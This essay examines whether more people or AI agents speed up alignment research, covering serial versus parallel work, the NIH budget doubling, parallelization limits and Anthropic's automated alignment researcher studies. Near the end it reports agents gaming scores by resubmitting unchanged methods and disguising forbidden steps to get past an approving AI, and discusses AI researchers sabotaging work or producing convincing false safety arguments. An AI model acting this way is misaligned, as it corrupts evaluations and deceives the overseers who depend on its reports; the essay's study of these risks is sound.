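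Soares also allowed for a less efficient field, in which only 10% of people do the parallel work correctly, and only half the time. Such a field would need 720 people to finish that work in 25 years (720 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 25 = 900). That is close to the roughly 730 technical staff that AI safety would have had in September 2026 if its growth continued, so on these numbers further hiring would soon stop helping. But Soares chose the numbers to explain his reasoning, and nobody knows how much of either kind of work alignment needs. He did say that 25 years felt fast for the theoretical parts.

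He was answering AI researchers who defend their work by saying it advances alignment more than capabilities. Suppose very capable AI is 26 years away, and a project completes all 900 person-years of parallel work but makes that AI arrive two years sooner. Alignment researchers would then have 24 years for the remaining work, which needs 25.

### Which alignment work is serial?

Soares thinks work that stays close to observing current models is mostly parallel, while work that needs new concepts is mostly serial. He compares the conceptual work to Einstein's development of general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, which he thinks required someone to spend years rethinking the basics. Some fields may need a new generation of researchers, because people who learn a half-finished theory as students are sometimes the first to see how to replace it.

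One commenter objected that all these examples come from mathematics and theoretical work, which may be the hardest kind of work to do in parallel. Engineering is much easier to divide among people, as the rapid technological progress of wartime suggests. The Manhattan Project tested an atomic bomb less than three years after the US Army took charge of the project in 1942, partly because it built several kinds of plant for producing bomb material at the same time. Penicillin reached mass production three years after the first patient was treated at Oxford, once many companies and laboratories were working on it.

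Another commenter replied that alignment researchers don't yet know how to solve their problem even in principle, so there is no well-specified work for thousands of engineers to do. Once somebody works out how to solve it, the field could use enormous numbers of people. The Manhattan Project fits this reply, since it is a good precedent for applying an accepted idea but a poor one for finding a new idea. Physicists already agreed on how fission worked and could measure whether a plant was producing enough material.

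More people can still help with serial work indirectly by taking over a researcher's other duties, teaching unfamiliar mathematics or managing the team. They also make good partnerships more likely. One commenter with experience in academia guessed that only one in 200 to 1,000 pairs of competent researchers would have similar enough approaches, and get on well enough, to make each other more productive on a new problem. At that rate, ten people, who form 45 pairs, would probably include no such partnership. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, which would include about 5 to 25.

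### Doubling the staff in the two-stage model

Soares's serial parts take 25 years no matter who attempts them, but finding a shared framework also depends on luck. If two groups start from different ideas, there is a better chance that one of them is right. If each group independently has a 5% chance of success in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10%.

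In the two-stage model, in which a framework has to form before a 7-year translation lag begins, the result depends on how much of this benefit a larger field gets:

| Effect of doubling the staff | Yearly chance of a framework | Median total | Chance of use within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20.5 years | 14% |
| Partial, because some people duplicate each other's work | 7% | 16.6 years | 20% |
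| Full, because every attempt is independent | 10% | 13.6 years | 27% |

Even with full independence, hiring could not bring the total lag below 7 years unless it also shortened the 7-year translation lag. It might do so, because engineering work is easier to divide among people than theory. If extra engineers cut the translation lag to 4 years, the chance of use within 10 years would rise from 14% to 26% without any improvement in the search for a framework. Doubling the yearly chance of finding a framework would raise it only slightly more.

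A field doesn't double overnight, either. Suppose staff numbers grow by 25% a year, which is plausible for alignment, and the number of independent attempts grows with them. The chance that no framework forms in *n* years is then:

0.95^(1 + 1.25 + 1.25² + … + 1.25^(*n* − 1))

The median total is 13.6 years, the same as if the field had doubled immediately. But the chance of use within 10 years is only 18%, because the framework has to form in the first three years, before most of the new people arrive. Growth therefore improves the chance of meeting distant deadlines much more than close ones.

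### Do larger fields produce new ideas faster?

These calculations assume that a larger field is at least as likely as a smaller one to find a framework. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which examines 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects, gives reason to doubt this. When a field published more papers each year, researchers kept citing the same established work, and the field's central ideas weren't replaced any faster. Chu and Evans call this pattern "ossification of canon".

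Their explanation, according to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), is that scientists with too many papers to read look for how each one relates to well-known research. New ideas that arrive too quickly also compete for attention, and few get enough to catch on. If something similar happened in alignment and doubling the staff lowered the yearly chance of a framework from 5% to 4%, the median total would rise to 24 years.

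Alignment may be too small for this effect. The papers Chu and Evans studied date from 1960 to 2014, with an average of nearly 7,000 a year per subject across 241 subjects. Roytburg and Miller's collection of conference papers has about 1,100 a year for AI safety and AI ethics combined. But alignment papers compete for readers with the rest of machine learning, which is far larger, so the field could be crowded even though it is small.

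A more basic difference is that alignment as a whole has no canon that could become entrenched. If researchers began to cite and build on the same few achievements, a first framework might be forming. The study therefore seems more relevant to how hard it is to replace a framework than to how hard it is to find one.

Cause and effect may also be reversed. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say that small new fields might explore different approaches until they settle on a fruitful canon, which then helps them grow. Large fields would then have stable canons because they are older, not because they are crowded, and their analysis can't rule this out.

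*Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, an analysis of 1.5 million preprints, also found that fields in their early stages consist of small teams of early-career researchers from varied backgrounds. Alignment is more like these young fields than like the large fields that produced the result about ossification.

### What did doubling the NIH budget do?

The budget of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research, nearly doubled from $13.6 billion in 1998 to $27.1 billion in 2003. Hur, Ghaffarzadegan and Hawley (2015), in *Effects of Government Spending on Research Workforce Development*, used this sudden increase to test whether more money makes young researchers more productive. Using national surveys from 1995, 2001 and 2003, they compared 3,669 biomedical postdocs, who hold temporary research jobs after a doctorate, before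 and after the increase, adjusting for differences in age, family, university and other factors.

After the increase, postdocs stayed in their temporary jobs longer, but on average the number of papers they published or presented at conferences did not change significantly. Foreign researchers with permanent residence did publish more, while American citizens only stayed longer.

The extra money may still have increased the total number of papers, because Hur and his co-authors measured output per person and the field could have grown. They also counted papers from the five years before each survey, which for people surveyed in 2001 included time before the increase. Publication counts don't measure the quality of the research, and with lags of 17 or 24 years, its main benefits to patients would have come much later.

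Their figures show that much of the money went into more and larger grants. The number of awards rose by 47% and the average grant by 23% after inflation. But applications rose by 43%, so an applicant's chance of success stayed at about 30%.

Competition for grants then got worse. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* compares the five years ending in 2003 with the five ending in 2015. The number of applicants rose from about 60,000 to nearly 90,000 while the number who won a grant stayed at about 27,500, so the share who won one fell from 46% to 31%. By 2015, inflation and cuts had also reduced the budget's purchasing power by 22%.

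American universities couldn't train enough new scientists in time for the surge, because a doctorate takes years. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* describes how researchers trained abroad filled many of the new postdoc positions, with no matching rise in permanent faculty jobs. Sampat (2023), in *Doubling Down*, calls the overall effects of the increase "mixed, at best". He attributes this partly to the rush to spend each year's budget and partly to the lack of growth afterwards, and recommends slower, sustained increases. His article is a commentary, and he admits it is hard to know what would have happened without the surge.

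Biomedical research was already very large when the surge began. According to *The writing on the wall*, the NIH budget had grown by about 9% a year from 1970 to 1998, and the surge raised annual growth to nearly 15%. Much of the new money probably paid for more of the same kinds of research. In a field as small as alignment, a grant might pay for the first serious attempt at a neglected idea. Philanthropic funders can also wait for good proposals instead of spending a fixed sum every year.

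The comparison with mature sciences holds better for the shortage of experienced people. American universities could hire postdocs faster than they could create permanent jobs, and alignment programs can likewise fill fellowships faster than the field can train supervisors.

### AI systems as added researchers

AI systems could relieve this shortage, because a company can start another thousand copies of a trained model without spending years teaching them. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI (a research group that tracks AI progress), argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that the extra copies wouldn't necessarily make research a thousand times faster.

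A factory that doubles its workers, machines and materials can make twice as many goods. But two research teams that do the same study have learned little more than one team would. Extra researchers speed up progress only if somebody can give them different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools for doing this parallelization technology, and in his account the useful amount of research is whichever is smaller:

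effective research = min(research effort available, research effort that can usefully run in parallel)

Suppose a company has 10,000 AI researchers but can keep only 2,000 of them on distinct, useful tasks. Buying another 10,000 would not produce more useful research, but better tools for coordinating them could double it.

Trammell gives two reasons for the limit. First, some experiments have steps that must wait for earlier ones. More computer chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but each experiment gets shorter only if the chips or methods get faster. Second, researchers have to plan different projects, learn from each other's results and combine them. Copies of one model tend to share biases, so they may all have the same idea. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

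What happens after AI takes over AI research depends, in his model, on how quickly parallelization technology improves:

- If it keeps up with the growing supply of AI researchers, progress can accelerate explosively, as conventional models predict.
- If it improves more slowly than that supply but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later.
- If it only keeps pace with ordinary exponential growth, research becomes faster without accelerating indefinitely.

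In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present a simple simulation in which fully automating software research and 5% of other research makes growth explode within six years. They also find that bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Trammell agrees that an explosion is likely, but thinks forecasts of its timing lack a number that people have barely studied.

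He proposes measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, and seeing at what group size the extra agents start to duplicate each other's work. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how far people can raise the limit.

AIs doing research could also get through serial work faster, which additional people can't do. If an AI thought ten times as fast as a person, each of Soares's 25-year parts would take it two and a half years. But suppose a fifth of each part still had to happen at human speed, perhaps because people had to understand and approve each new concept. That fifth would take 5 years and the rest 2, so each part would take 7 years. Making the AI a hundred times as fast as a person would save less than two more years.

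### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

The best evidence that AI systems can already speed up some alignment research comes from Anthropic, which announced in April 2026 that AI agents had outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they built the agents partly because they had far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them.

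A larger study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten faults that researchers can already measure, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see each other's results. Each agent read the relevant research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

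The score was based on three to five tests for each fault. For each test, the team calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the method had covered:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 40% to 70% would have closed half the gap. The team combined the tests using a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* shares together and takes the *n*th root. For example, shares of 80%, 50% and 20% give a score of 43%. One test without improvement was enough to make a method's overall score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by working only on the easiest test. The team also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

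Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. On all ten faults, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The gains mostly held up in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, while the people received $150.

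Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the setup of the comparison favoured the agents. The human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents had roughly 150 scored attempts at each fault. The best of 150 attempts will also look a little better than it is, because some scores are high by luck. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human ideas closed 20%. But Anthropic reports that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

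The study also provides some evidence about Trammell's limit. When the team stopped the five agents from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap they closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Sharing results seems to have made the group more productive, though the team ran each version only once. The agents also tended to try similar ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, and the variety of their ideas declined slightly over time.

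In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap across all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This result covers only the ten faults the team measured, and nobody checked whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

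### Open-ended research

The agents in Anthropic's study always knew what a better result would look like. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without that advantage. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to describe and control a language model's personas, and the other was how to detect when data no longer resemble a model's training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper.

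The reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing faults in their computing environment. Their surveys of earlier research impressed the reviewers, who also noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents gave up good ideas after small, unconvincing tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

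The agents also made poor use of criticism. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning their experiments. This suggests that AI systems may be better at spotting weak research than at improving it. But both papers were bad, so the AI reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

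Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approaches. A second attempt at one question, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems. The team planned to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well in Anthropic's study, so a more capable model can't explain the difference in results. The set-ups differed in several ways, but the most obvious explanation is that Anthropic's agents could use a reliable score to decide which ideas to keep, while the others had to rely on their own judgment.

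### Problems without an agreed measure of success

Automated research should therefore speed up alignment most where researchers already agree on a test. People can write the test and have agents search for methods that pass it. If automation cut the translation lag in the two-stage model from 7 years to 1, but left the yearly chance of finding a framework at 5%, the chance of use within 10 years would rise from 14% to 37%. The median total wait would still be 14.5 years, nearly all of it spent waiting for the framework. Work that doesn't need a framework would take about a year.

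Faster research could even be harmful where researchers have no agreed test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) distinguishes three ways automated alignment might fail. The AIs doing the research could sabotage it, or they could do their best and find no solution. They could also produce a convincing argument that the next system is safe, without people or other AIs noticing that it is wrong. Developers would then release a dangerous system believing they had aligned it.

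Asking more copies of a model to check the work may not catch more serious errors. Suppose five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a serious error. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If they all have the same blind spot, the chance is still 20%. The research lag could then appear very short because nobody had noticed that the work was flawed.

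Research on a measurable fault can still be hard to automate if each test takes a long time. In Anthropic's study, five agents each made about 30 attempts at each fault, with half an hour of training per attempt. If a fault appeared only after a model had worked on its own for five days, 30 attempts in a row would take at least 150 days. More agents would help only with attempts that didn't build on earlier results. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, for which feedback is easier to get.

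The team also found misconduct in 39 of its agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden step to get it past the AI that approved their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the agents were easier to catch because they often described what they were doing in their written reasoning. A model that was better at hiding its intentions could do more damage, especially on a problem with no independent score to check its claims against.

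### Starting slow agendas for AI to finish

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov argues for starting slow theoretical agendas now and leaving AI to finish them. His case would be stronger if AI got better at open-ended research. A three-year head start would save little time, since an AI working ten times as fast as people could do the same work in less than four months. The human work would mainly be useful for showing which questions matter.

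Anthropic's results support this to some extent. All the agents could draw on published research, and when the team removed the survey of that research in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, again in a single run. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea as a starting point made no clear difference to their scores, which seems to count against Nesov. The agents apparently benefited from years of earlier human work even though they didn't need another suggestion. Nobody has tested whether a half-finished theory of agency would help in the same way.

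Nikola Jurkovic replied to Nesov that people who plan to hand their work to AI should have different priorities from people who plan to finish it themselves. He advised those planning a handoff to make the agenda credible to AI company leaders and get wide agreement on how it would help. He also advised them to put themselves in a position to supervise AI agents, since companies may want to hire experts to do this, and to postpone engineering-heavy projects until AI greatly reduces the work involved. He noted that this advice can conflict, because engineering projects may be the easiest way to earn credibility.

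Help with engineering seems to be arriving first, since the agents Kirgis and colleagues tested handled it easily. Credibility is a bigger problem for the agendas Nesov has in mind. Agent foundations would benefit most from help with slow theoretical work, but its researchers haven't agreed on their definitions or persuaded the rest of the field that the results will be useful.

One reader doubted that theorists could get around this problem by renting the companies' models, because companies might keep most of their computing power for their own research once AI could do it well. Companies might also restrict access to their strongest models, for example to prevent cyberattacks. If progress were fast enough, even a 90-day delay in access could leave outsiders with much weaker AI researchers than the companies had.

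Theorists who do get access will still have to decide what to ask for. An AI could search for proofs and software could check them, so that part of agent foundations may soon go much faster. But finding and checking proofs doesn't establish whether a definition of agency captures what matters about a real system. Before handing over the work, theorists could usefully write down what evidence would show that a proposed definition is wrong.
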